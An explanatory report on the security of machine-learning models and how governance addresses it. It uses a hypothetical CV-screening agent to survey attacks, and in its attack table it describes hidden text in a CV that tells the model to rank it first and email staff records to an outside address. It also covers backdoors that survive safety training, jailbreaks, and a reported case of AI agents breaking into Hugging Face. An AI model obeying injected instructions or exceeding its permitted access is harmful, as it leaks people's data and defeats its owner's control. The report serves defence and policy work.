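# The security of machine-learning models in AI governance

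## How machine-learning models are attacked

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its developers choose a mathematical structure with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training algorithm changes the weights until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. A spam filter trained this way relies on weights that separate spam from ordinary mail in its examples, not on a written definition of spam. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, learns to predict the next fragment of text from the text so far. Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning models and of defences against them. These attacks make a model err, leak information or stall. They differ from attacks that use a working model against someone else, such as a fraudster's use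 of a chatbot to write convincing emails.

The field's reference vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It treats predictive AI, which sorts or scores its inputs, separately from generative AI, which produces text or images. It excludes accidental failures, such as inaccuracy, and leaves attacks on the computers that host a model to conventional cybersecurity.

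### An applicant-screening system

A hypothetical employer receives more job applications than its recruiters can read. It downloads an open-weight language model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run and modify. It then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset, in this case several years of past applications and the recruiter's decision on each. The finished system reads CVs from strangers, ranks the applicants, queries the personnel database and sends emails.

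The ranking is predictive and the emails are generative, so both halves of the NIST taxonomy apply. The system is also an agent, meaning software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on its output and feeds the results back to it. It can therefore turn a wrong output into a sent email.

### From data collection to updates

An attacker could have tampered with the training data of the employer's model long before the employer downloaded it. Developers of large language models gather training text from many public sources, many of which no one vets. Some dataset publishers supply only a list of web addresses, and an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can replace its content before the next developer fetches it. The employer's own data has a similar weakness, because outsiders wrote the past applications. Insiders who label the examples can also mislabel them.

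Developers usually train a general model on the bulk of the text first, then adjust it with example answers and with human judgements about which of several answers is better. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) treats these two adjustments as separate stages because different people can corrupt them. A data curator can insert bad instructions into the example answers, while an evaluator can falsify the judgements.

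Next the developer packages the weights with the files needed to run them and posts the package on a public hub. At this stage an attacker may tamper with the weights, the loading code or a software library the package depends on. A cryptographic signature would show whether a file had changed since its developer released it, but Batzolis and colleagues note that no signing standard is widely adopted and that many models circulate without any integrity check. Attackers can also exploit the common practice of compressing a model by storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Researchers have built models that appear harmless at full precision but become harmful once a user compresses them.

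Once a model is deployed, anyone who can send it an input is a potential attacker. Updates expose the earlier stages to attack again. New versions often install automatically through a trusted channel, without human review, and the system's own records may become training data for its successor. If a hiring model ranks a manipulated CV highly, its successor could learn from that CV as an example of a good application.

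Batzolis and colleagues conclude that controls added at deployment seldom repair a compromise that entered while the model was being made. They derived their life cycle from earlier literature and took no measurements, so "seldom" is a judgement, though the evidence on backdoors below gives it some support. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) conclude from a similar eight-stage scheme that defenders need to know what an attacker poisoned, since training text, a document store and a monitoring log need different defences.

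### What attackers want and what they know

Security engineers ask whether an attack breaks confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people learn the screening system's secrets, which include the CVs, the personnel records and the fine-tuned weights. Integrity means that the system does what it was intended to do, which is to rank applicants by merit as the employer defined it. Availability means that recruiters have timely and reliable use of the system. An attacker could disrupt that use with a CV whose hidden text gives the model a long, pointless task.

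Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" where conventional cybersecurity uses "confidentiality", and they apply it to secrets about the model as well as about people. For generative AI they add a fourth attacker goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the model's output. Natanzi and Tang add fairness and accountability, among others, to the list. In hiring, for example, an attack that quietly marks down one group of applicants would violate both integrity and fairness.

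Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the model's architecture. Researchers make this strong assumption mainly to learn how a system would fare in the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can only send queries and study the answers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods can deceive a classifier with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between, such as those where the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

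Applicants can learn more about the employer's model than the employer might suppose. They see only an upload form and a reply, as black-box attackers would, but the base model is public. An applicant who guesses which base model the employer chose can download it, inspect it completely and test CVs on it at home. The applicant lacks only the changes that fine-tuning made. Attacks often transfer from one model to another, so a CV that works against the public version has some chance of working against the employer's.

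### The families of attack

Evasion alters the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. In well-known demonstrations, researchers caused models to assign the wrong label by changing images too slightly for a person to notice, or by putting black and white stickers on road signs. Attackers outside the laboratory have used cruder methods. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, some using masks or videos of other people.

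Data poisoning is tampering with the data that a model learns from or retrieves information from. It can degrade the whole model or change its output on only a few chosen inputs. Microsoft's chatbot Tay kept learning from the people who talked to it on Twitter. In 2016, users poisoned it, and Microsoft took it down less than 24 hours after its launch.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can plant one by pairing the trigger with a chosen answer in the training data, or by changing the model's weights directly. Ordinary accuracy tests are likely to miss it because their examples do not contain the trigger.

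Supply-chain attacks reach the victim through the outside models, data, software, hardware and services from which an AI system is built. Many of these attacks, such as malicious libraries, are familiar from other software. Vassilev and colleagues add a further threat, the poisoned model, which a supplier or an impostor offers for others to build on.

Model extraction means copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it and studying the answers. Attackers often use the copy to prepare other attacks that require knowledge of the model's internals.

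In a membership inference attack, the attacker uses a model's outputs to work out whether a given record was in its training data. Revealing membership alone can be damaging, for example when the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease. A related attack recovers the data itself. When prompted with the right opening words, language models have produced email addresses and telephone numbers from their training text.

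In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model does what the attacker wants. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user and types the instructions, and indirect when the instructions arrive in a document or web page, in which case the user is often the victim. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses restrictions on a model's output, such as its refusals of harmful requests. Natanzi and Tang treat jailbreaking as one possible aim of prompt injection, alongside stealing data and misusing tools.

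Each family has a plausible counterpart in the screening system.

| Family | Where the attacker acts | What is at stake | Example in the screening system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Deployment | Integrity | An applicant rewords a CV, adding no qualification, until the model ranks it near the top |
| Data poisoning | Data collection | Integrity | An insider alters the recorded decisions on past applications, and the model learns to mark down graduates of one college |
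| Backdoor | Training | Integrity | A contractor pairs a rare phrase with high scores in the fine-tuning data, then sells the phrase to applicants |
| Supply-chain attack | Packaging and distribution | Integrity, confidentiality | An impostor posts an altered copy of a popular model under a similar name, and the employer downloads it |
| Model extraction | Deployment | Confidentiality | A coaching firm submits invented CVs, records which ones win interviews and trains an imitation of the ranking |
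| Membership inference | Deployment | Confidentiality | Someone with access to the scores works out whether a colleague's old application was in the training data |
| Direct prompt injection | Deployment | Confidentiality | A junior recruiter talks the system into showing salaries from the personnel database |
| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Integrity, confidentiality | White text on a white page tells the model to rank the CV first and email staff records to an outside address |

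Real attackers can combine attacks from more than one row. The hidden text in the last example could contain a backdoor's trigger, or it could stay in a document store until a later search retrieves it. The harm depends heavily on what the system is allowed to do. As Natanzi and Tang point out, the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

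### Why these weaknesses differ from software bugs

A programmer can fix an ordinary software bug by finding the faulty line of code, correcting it and releasing a patch. A model has no such line to correct, because its behaviour comes from the combined effect of weights learned in training. Publishing the weights does not solve this problem, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit them for vulnerabilities as they often can with open-source software.

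Prompt injection shows the difference most clearly because it resembles an old bug, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a poorly written program executes them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately. A language model, however, receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's CV in a single stream of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, observes that current defences are attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently has none. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

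Retraining a model is the nearest equivalent to patching software, but it may not remove the fault. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors planted in a pre-trained model survived both the user's own fine-tuning and additional safety training. The employer therefore cannot rely on fine-tuning with its past applications to remove a backdoor from the model it downloaded. Some methods remove backdoors by deleting parts of the network or retraining it, but only after somebody has detected the backdoor. Researchers also designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers with a fixed trigger. The employer could in principle train a new model from scratch on clean data, but it downloaded a model because it lacked the data and computing power to do so.

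Developers also cannot prove that a repair has worked. Modern cryptography often relies on algorithms formally proven secure under stated conditions, but the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no such proofs. People adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Some defences also reduce accuracy. For example, training a model on hostile examples makes it harder to deceive but usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

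The NCSC suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant that outsiders can persuade to misuse its authority. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a complete fix, and reconsidering the use of a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. For example, an employer cannot patch a model's susceptibility to an instruction hidden in a CV, but it can use ordinary software to block the component that reads CVs from accessing the personnel database.

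## How model security became a policy question, and whether it needs its own review

People have tried to slip past spam filters and manipulate recommendation algorithms for decades. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer rewrites messages to get past the filter and the filter's designer tries to anticipate the changes. Research on evading neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition and chatbots, began almost a decade later. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) traces it to work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. Most later studies adopted one standard measure, the share of deliberately altered inputs that a model still classifies correctly, but it remained unclear how that measure applied to real deployments.

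### From research to government guidelines

Policymakers came late to the security of machine-learning systems. In *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain*, written for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, Herpig (2020) complained that the debate on protecting these systems was almost entirely among technical researchers and standards writers. He named personnel decisions among the areas where security would affect individuals.

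Herpig made eight recommendations to governments and the private sector. The first was to start with ordinary information security, because an attacker is likely to reach a model's training data by breaking into a cloud server or a developer's account. For high-risk uses, he asked decision-makers to consider rewarding breach detection throughout the supply chain and requiring organisations to share information about breaches. He wanted developers to digitally sign datasets, software libraries and pre-trained models. He also recommended fail-safes for high-risk models, including a person who could intervene where feasible, a permanent forum for exchanging threat information, and basic security training for everyone who works directly with models.

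In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Poison in the Well*, a report on the tools, pre-trained models and datasets that developers share. It made ten recommendations to the US government. Defence and intelligence agencies would fund research into new attacks and list the most critical shared resources, which the government would evaluate and offer from a trusted source. Government bodies would consider setting up red teams, groups that attack a system to test it, and Congress would consider grants for cleaning up common resources. The report repeatedly discusses rivalry with China and Russia. It calls for an international dialogue on which resources states should not attack, and for the United States to keep its dominance in producing them. Companies that only used models had little to do under this plan, although the employer with the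 applicant-screening system would have benefited from a vetted source of models.

CSET and the Stanford Cyber Policy Center then held a workshop in July 2022 with specialists from industry, universities, law and government. The resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), contains much more advice for companies. It recommends that organisations that build or deploy models manage security risk throughout the life cycle and share what they learn about attacks. It also recommends that people generally know when a model is helping to decide something as serious as their employment or credit. US agencies, it says, should explain how their existing powers over cybersecurity apply to AI, and offer test beds and audits as well as written standards. The report advises against a new law on "AI hacking", which could easily become too broad.

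In November 2023 the UK's NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with agencies from more than a dozen other countries, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The guidelines advise providers of AI systems on design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They are not legally binding, and the agencies intended organisations to read them alongside established cybersecurity practice.

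By then governments had accepted that models need their own protection. It was less clear who inside an organisation should provide it, and whether that person should run a new review or extend an existing one.

### The case for a dedicated review

The people who build a model often hand it to others to run. Gupta and Galinkin (2020) argue in *Green Lighting ML* that knowledge about attacks is lost in this handover. The engineers who deploy a model concentrate on keeping it available and able to handle heavy use. They understand general security practice but often do not know the details of the model or its exposure to attacks such as model extraction. Written descriptions of models and datasets could pass on this knowledge, but Gupta and Galinkin suspect that few people produce them because the work is manual and nobody enforces it. Their paper is a short argument and includes no measurements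 of its own.

At the hypothetical employer, even more parties are involved. The developer of the open-weight model knows what text it was trained on. A data scientist at the employer knows how the fine-tuning went, the IT department grants access to the personnel database, and recruiters see only the rankings. None of them is responsible for asking whether a stranger's CV could make the system email staff records to an outside address, and a dedicated review would give someone that responsibility.

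The best-known evidence on skills and tools is now old. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020). At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 said that AI security mattered to their business, but only five claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Many security analysts assumed that the popular libraries for building models already protected against adversarial attacks, as they might expect of mature software from a large company. One analyst said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic" and worried mainly about malware and targeted phishing emails.

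The study's most quoted figure varies between accounts. In their findings, Siva Kumar and colleagues report that 22 of 25 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and that three others, all government bodies, gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently because it counts those three as unprepared, and Herpig repeated that version. Gupta and Galinkin wrote instead that 22 of 28 companies did nothing to secure their systems.

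On any of these counts most of the organisations were unprepared, but the sample was small and left out start-ups. It also leaned towards fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, where preparation is likely to be better than elsewhere, so organisations in general may have been even less prepared in 2020. The interviews cannot show how well prepared security teams are in 2026, because chatbots have since made attacks on models much more familiar.

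Later studies help only a little in deciding whether model security needs its own review. In the interviews for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), practitioners often did not distinguish attacks on models from other security problems. Some moved from evasion to cryptographic keys within a single sentence. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) cites a study of 83 participants in which security awareness was low overall. A 2024 survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners how they used AI and compared their answers with the six attacks that researchers study most. The assumptions behind all six attacks applied in practice, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that few real attackers would have.

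The 2024 result is a stronger argument for expertise than for a separate procedure. A reviewer has to judge which published attacks are plausible against a particular system. The screening system is more exposed than most because its base model is public. A company that kept its model private could worry less about attacks that require inspecting the weights. A security team with only a general list of attacks could easily misjudge both cases.

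Security teams might eventually learn from incidents at other organisations, but those organisations have little incentive to describe them. Several participants in the CSET workshop felt that companies are reluctant to disclose flaws in AI because these attract more attention than ordinary software flaws. Musser and colleagues add that companies may prefer not to find such flaws. Detecting an attack can also require machine-learning expertise that a cybersecurity team lacks.

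Correspondingly few flaws in machine-learning models, or attacks on them, had been publicly recorded. In September 2022 the workshop's organisers knew of only one such flaw in the US National Vulnerability Database, where security teams look up known software flaws. A catalogue of attacks on AI kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, held 15 cases. Only one of them, the poisoning of the Tay chatbot, looked like a real attack of a type that researchers study. Musser and colleagues thought the catalogue probably missed many attacks because victims feared publicity.

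This silence is a good reason to look for weaknesses before an attacker finds them, but a weaker reason for a separate review, since an organisation that would rather not know about a flaw can keep the review shallow or skip it. Herpig's proposal that organisations share information about breaches addresses the incentive more directly.

### The case against

Many laboratory attacks on models depend on gradients, which are calculations of how each small change to an input would shift the model's output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found no real case that involved such calculations. They also examined data from a cybersecurity company that uses a deep-learning model to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the model was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort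 by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been familiar for decades.

Real systems also contain more than a model. Facebook's spam detection passes events through several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted last. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers who measure an attack's difficulty by its number of queries therefore miss the human labour, which may matter more to a criminal. Apruzzese and colleagues advise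 defenders to deal with the most likely threats first, because attackers choose the method that works with the fewest resources.

I would not read this as proof that sophisticated attacks are absent.

 

The researchers saw only the pages the detector was uncertain about, so they would never have seen a page crafted well enough for the detector to confidently classify it as harmless. When they presented the paper, they conceded that they could not yet prove the claim in its title.

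The phishing pages also show that a simple attack can still be an attack on a model. Their makers used old tricks, but the tricks confused a classifier, and a stricter password policy would not have prevented that. Prompt injection is even simpler, because an applicant can type an instruction into a CV without knowing any mathematics. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Musser and colleagues noticed users working together on prompts that made it ignore its safety guidelines. The study by Apruzzese and colleagues is a good argument against spending most of a review on gradient calculations, but it doesn't justify leaving the model out.

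*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) counts an attack as real only if it is a malicious act against an organisation outside academia, and finds that many published "real-world" cases do not qualify. Academics who meant no harm carried out some of them. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal, or the defender could largely have prevented it with existing techniques outside machine learning.

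The employer could apply that last point with little effort. Limiting the number of applications from one source would hinder a coaching firm that submits invented CVs to probe the ranking. A recruiter could check the qualifications of everyone on the shortlist, which would make a doctored CV less useful. Neither measure changes the model. But nobody would see why the limit matters without knowing that applicants can probe a ranking, and a conventional review might not raise that possibility.

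A similar dispute reached the US Congress in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, reported that two members of the House, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, were introducing a bill to create new security standards for companies. Two weeks later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, published *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026), which agreed that lawmakers had reason to worry but urged them to base AI cybersecurity rules on best practices. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, likewise point out that although breaches by AI may feel new, there are longstanding security practices.

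EFF's argument starts from AI systems that break into other people's computers, whereas a model-security review mostly concerns people who attack the AI system, but the two overlap considerably. Tight permissions and separated networks would contain a hiring system that followed instructions in a malicious CV or an agent that strayed from its task. Conventional security practice is less useful for determining whether a downloaded model contains a backdoor or whether rewording a CV can make it rank higher.

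The more practical objection is that a separate review would duplicate existing work. In a joint letter posted by the American Fintech Council, trade associations ask the US administration to build on established guidance instead of duplicating or fragmenting it. Businesses have an interest in fewer new requirements, and the letter is more about AI-driven cyber risk than attacks on models. Still, the objection holds for the screening system, because a conventional security review and a separate AI review would both cover who can read the personnel database, what the logs record and whether the software supplier is reliable.

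Two reviews could also leave a gap. The conventional team might approve the database connection assuming that the AI team had tested the model's behaviour, while the AI team assumed that the database would refuse any improper request. Musser and colleagues also warn against "outsourcing" security to a separate team, because developers who think about security only after building a model may find its weaknesses difficult or impossible to remove.

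### Putting AI questions into the existing process

Some of the strongest advocates for attention to model security have not asked for a separate process. Gupta and Galinkin want automated checks in the tools developers already use, with a simple signal when a model passes, because they think engineers are more likely to look for such a signal than to read documentation. Herpig proposes auditing only the parts specific to machine learning and relying on existing certificates for the underlying servers and networks. A supplier whose model runs on a certified cloud service would then not have to pay for the cloud to be examined again.

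Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft propose amending the company's Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for finding flaws while programmers are still writing the software. Their additions include automated attacks during testing and logs that security analysts can read. Microsoft developed the lifecycle after the Code Red worm of 2001 exploited a single faulty line in its server software. Early in 2002 the company stopped new development for two months and paired security experts with programmers to fix known flaws. Reported vulnerabilities later fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of its database software. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the new practices, since much else about the products changed, but they suggest why the team preferred to extend an existing routine.

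The CSET workshop recommended the same course. Musser and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in models differ from ordinary software flaws. They may have no patch, they can come and go as a model learns from new data, and it can be unclear what counts as a flaw. For example, someone wearing sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera may be attacking it or just keeping the sun out of their eyes. The participants still did not think these differences justified a separate set of processes. They urged organisations to experiment with extending the existing ones, but cautioned against giving the work to existing security teams without more training and resources.

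That was the judgement of a group of specialists, and nobody had tested it by comparing organisations that took each approach. The advice has nonetheless lasted. After a congressional hearing in June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury told companies to assess their adoption of AI as part of their broader cyber and privacy risk programme.

For the employer, the combined approach would mean adding questions to steps that its security team already carries out.

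| Existing step | Usual question | Added question |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier check | Does the supplier fix flaws promptly? | Who trained the model, and on what data? |
| Access control | Which accounts can read the personnel database? | Could text in a CV make the system misuse that access? |
| Security testing | Can an outsider break in through the upload form? | Can a tester raise a CV's rank without adding a qualification? |
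| Handling of flaws | How soon will the IT department install a patch? | What will the employer do if there is no patch? |
| Monitoring | Do the logs show failed logins? | Do they show what the model read and did? |

This arrangement addresses the complaint about duplication fairly well. One team asks about the database once, and the person who grants access hears about prompt injection in the same conversation. It also keeps the effort in proportion to the risk. A tool that suggests titles for internal memos and has no access to anything confidential might need only a few lines of answers.

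Adding model questions and tests to an existing security review solves the hand-off problem only if the right people have to answer. A network engineer cannot say what data was used for fine-tuning, and may write "not applicable" to get the form finished. The data scientist who did the fine-tuning should answer that question, and someone experienced in attacking models should run the added tests. A small employer may have to hire that tester from outside. If an employer does neither, the extra questions will produce little besides paperwork, as critics who wanted a dedicated review expected.

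Existing processes also do not always trigger a review when a model needs one. Security teams commonly review new suppliers and substantial changes to code. One workshop participant remarked that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code, while adding defences can take hundreds. A team that judged risk by the size of the change could approve the model with little scrutiny. The employer could also fine-tune the screening model on another year of applications without changing any code. The process therefore needs to treat new weights and new training data as changes that require review.

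Of the existing security practices, the one for disclosing flaws is the hardest to apply to machine-learning models. Researchers who find a software flaw normally tell the supplier in private and stay quiet until a patch is ready. Participants at the workshop described by Musser and colleagues disagreed about what to do when no patch is likely. One thought the lack of a patch strengthened the case for secrecy, because publication would help attackers, while another thought it weakened the case, because users who knew of the flaw could at least protect themselves. The report records no consensus on whether or how to change the practice.

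On balance, the combined process is the better default, provided that the organisation pays for the expertise. A separate specialist examination still makes sense for systems whose failure could seriously harm people. The workshop's definition of a high-risk system includes those that influence access to employment, so the employer could commission such an examination of its screening model. It could then handle the findings through its ordinary security process, where the people who control the database and the email server would have to act on them.

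## What laws and standards now require

An organisation can usually choose how to include models in its security review, but the law increasingly determines some of what that review must cover. The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, will require providers of certain systems to guard against attacks on their models that it names. Other laws protect AI systems only as part of protecting software, devices or financial services in general. Governments and standards bodies have also published a good deal of voluntary guidance.

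The main binding duties differ in whom they bind, when they start and what a company must be able to show.

| Law | Who must comply | Applies from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 December 2027 for recruitment and other listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Technical documentation and a declaration of conformity |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Adherence to a code of practice, or another adequate way of showing compliance |
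| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU | 11 September 2026 for reporting, 11 December 2027 for most other duties | A cybersecurity risk assessment, technical documentation and a declaration of conformity |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU | 17 January 2025 | Test results and a register of technology contracts |
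| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 524B | Companies seeking US approval for connected medical devices | March 2023 | A plan for handling vulnerabilities and a list of software components |

### The postponed dates

The AI Act places its heaviest requirements on two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. The second is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists education, credit scoring, policing, and employment and worker management among these uses.

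The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for these two groups but left the core requirements unchanged. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Legislators attributed the delay to the lack of technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, however, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies against planning for another extension if the standards are late again.

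A high-risk system put into service before its group's start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems meant for public authorities follow a separate rule. An employer that began screening applicants with such a system in mid-2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for some time. Switching to a different base model would probably end that exemption. It is less clear whether fine-tuning the same model on another year of applications would end it, but the employer would be unwise to assume that it can keep retraining indefinitely without coming under the Act.

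### Is the employer a provider or a deployer?

The screening system is high-risk if the employer uses it to hire in the EU. Annex III covers AI intended for recruitment, including systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task such as sorting files by type. That exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants by their likely merit is profiling.

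Most of the security duties then fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The hypothetical employer is both, because it fine-tuned the model, connected it to the personnel database and email server, and uses the result. It has sold nothing, but under the Act a developer also puts a system into service by using it for its own purposes. The employer might argue that an internal tool isn't under anyone's name, but I doubt a regulator would accept this, since a high-risk system would then have no provider.

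An employer that bought a finished screening product and used it unchanged would normally be only a deployer. It would have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It could become the provider by putting its own name on the product or substantially modifying it.

Fine-tuning does not normally make the employer responsible for the underlying language model as well. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a company that modifies a general-purpose model should count as the provider of the modified version only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning on a few years of job applications would take a tiny fraction of that.

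### The attacks in Article 15(5)

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The protective measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, and must address five listed AI-specific problems "where appropriate".

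Article 15(5) uses "data poisoning" to mean manipulation of the training dataset. At the employer, this would include an insider altering the recorded decisions on past applications. Much of the technical literature uses the term more broadly, to include tampering with documents that a finished model retrieves. Such an attack would still come under the general duty to resist attempts to alter a system's outputs.

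Model poisoning is the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. As provider of the screening system, an employer that starts from a downloaded model must take appropriate measures against a backdoor that someone else planted in it. The employer cannot avoid this duty by blaming the model's original developer.

The Act also covers inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, which it calls adversarial examples or model evasion. A CV reworded until the system ranks it near the top seems to fit, but it is hard to say where an attack begins. Applicants have always presented themselves favourably, and many now take advice on how to satisfy screening software. The employer invites CVs, so a flattering one may not be an "unauthorised" attempt to alter the system's output. Text hidden from human readers is much more clearly an attack. The employer will have to decide for itself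 what counts as an attack before it can test for evasion.

The Act does not define the next item, confidentiality attacks. The term most naturally refers to model extraction and membership inference. The employer cannot wait until December 2027 to secure personal information, because EU data-protection law already requires appropriate security for applicants' records.

"Model flaws" is the vaguest entry. It could include any weakness that a model learns in training and an outsider can exploit, even if nobody planted it, such as giving high scores to a particular phrase. A provider that reads the term too narrowly may miss such weaknesses, but a very broad reading would make every inaccuracy a security problem.

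The Act's list of five security problems omits prompt injection, which researchers described and named in 2022, a year after the Commission proposed the Act. The omission probably makes little legal difference, because an instruction hidden in a CV, for example, is an input designed to cause a mistake, and it alters the system's output. But a reviewer who treats the list as a complete checklist could miss this kind of attack.

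For each problem, the Act calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks "where appropriate", so a provider may sometimes justify doing less. In the case of the insider who changed past hiring decisions, the employer could, for example, prevent some tampering by limiting who can edit the records, and detect the rest by comparing them with the original letters to applicants. It might respond by suspending the ranking, then resolve the problem by restoring the correct records and retraining the model. In the meantime, it could control the damage by having recruiters read every application themselves.

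The provider must describe its cybersecurity measures in the system's technical documentation. For recruitment systems, it also carries out the conformity assessment, the formal check against the Act's requirements, without an outside body. Authorities can request the documents later, but no independent tester has to attack the model before release, so a reluctant provider can still examine it only superficially.

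### A route through the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which range from baby monitors to computer programs. Manufacturers have had to report serious incidents and exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, the main obligations apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for recruitment systems.

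A product can come under both laws, and the CRA contains a provision to spare its manufacturer from proving the same thing twice. A high-risk AI system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if both the product and the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet the CRA's essential security requirements, and if the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

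Because of that last condition, a manufacturer cannot just protect the login page and ignore attacks on the model. According to the CRA's preamble, the risk assessment for such a product should consider AI-specific weaknesses, including data poisoning and adversarial attacks. This route does not cover the rest of Article 15, so the manufacturer still has to show under the AI Act that the system is accurate and robust.

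A company that sells screening software for employers to install could use the provision. The hypothetical employer has to meet Article 15 directly, because the CRA applies to products supplied on the EU market and the employer does not supply its system to anyone else.

Standards for the CRA are at an early stage. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first one appeared on 18 November 2026 and sets general principles for a wide range of products. More than 30 standards are in preparation.

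### Standards that give a presumption of compliance

Article 15(5) sets out what a provider must resist but not how much resistance is enough. The EU normally leaves such detail to harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has cited one of these European standards in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law, though a regulator can still challenge the company. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards lists cybersecurity among the subjects on which it has requested standards, and explains that each cited standard will have an annex matching its clauses to the Act's requirements.

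Work on the standards is badly behind schedule. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations that work together, to write them by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the two organisations missed both this deadline and a later one in August 2025.

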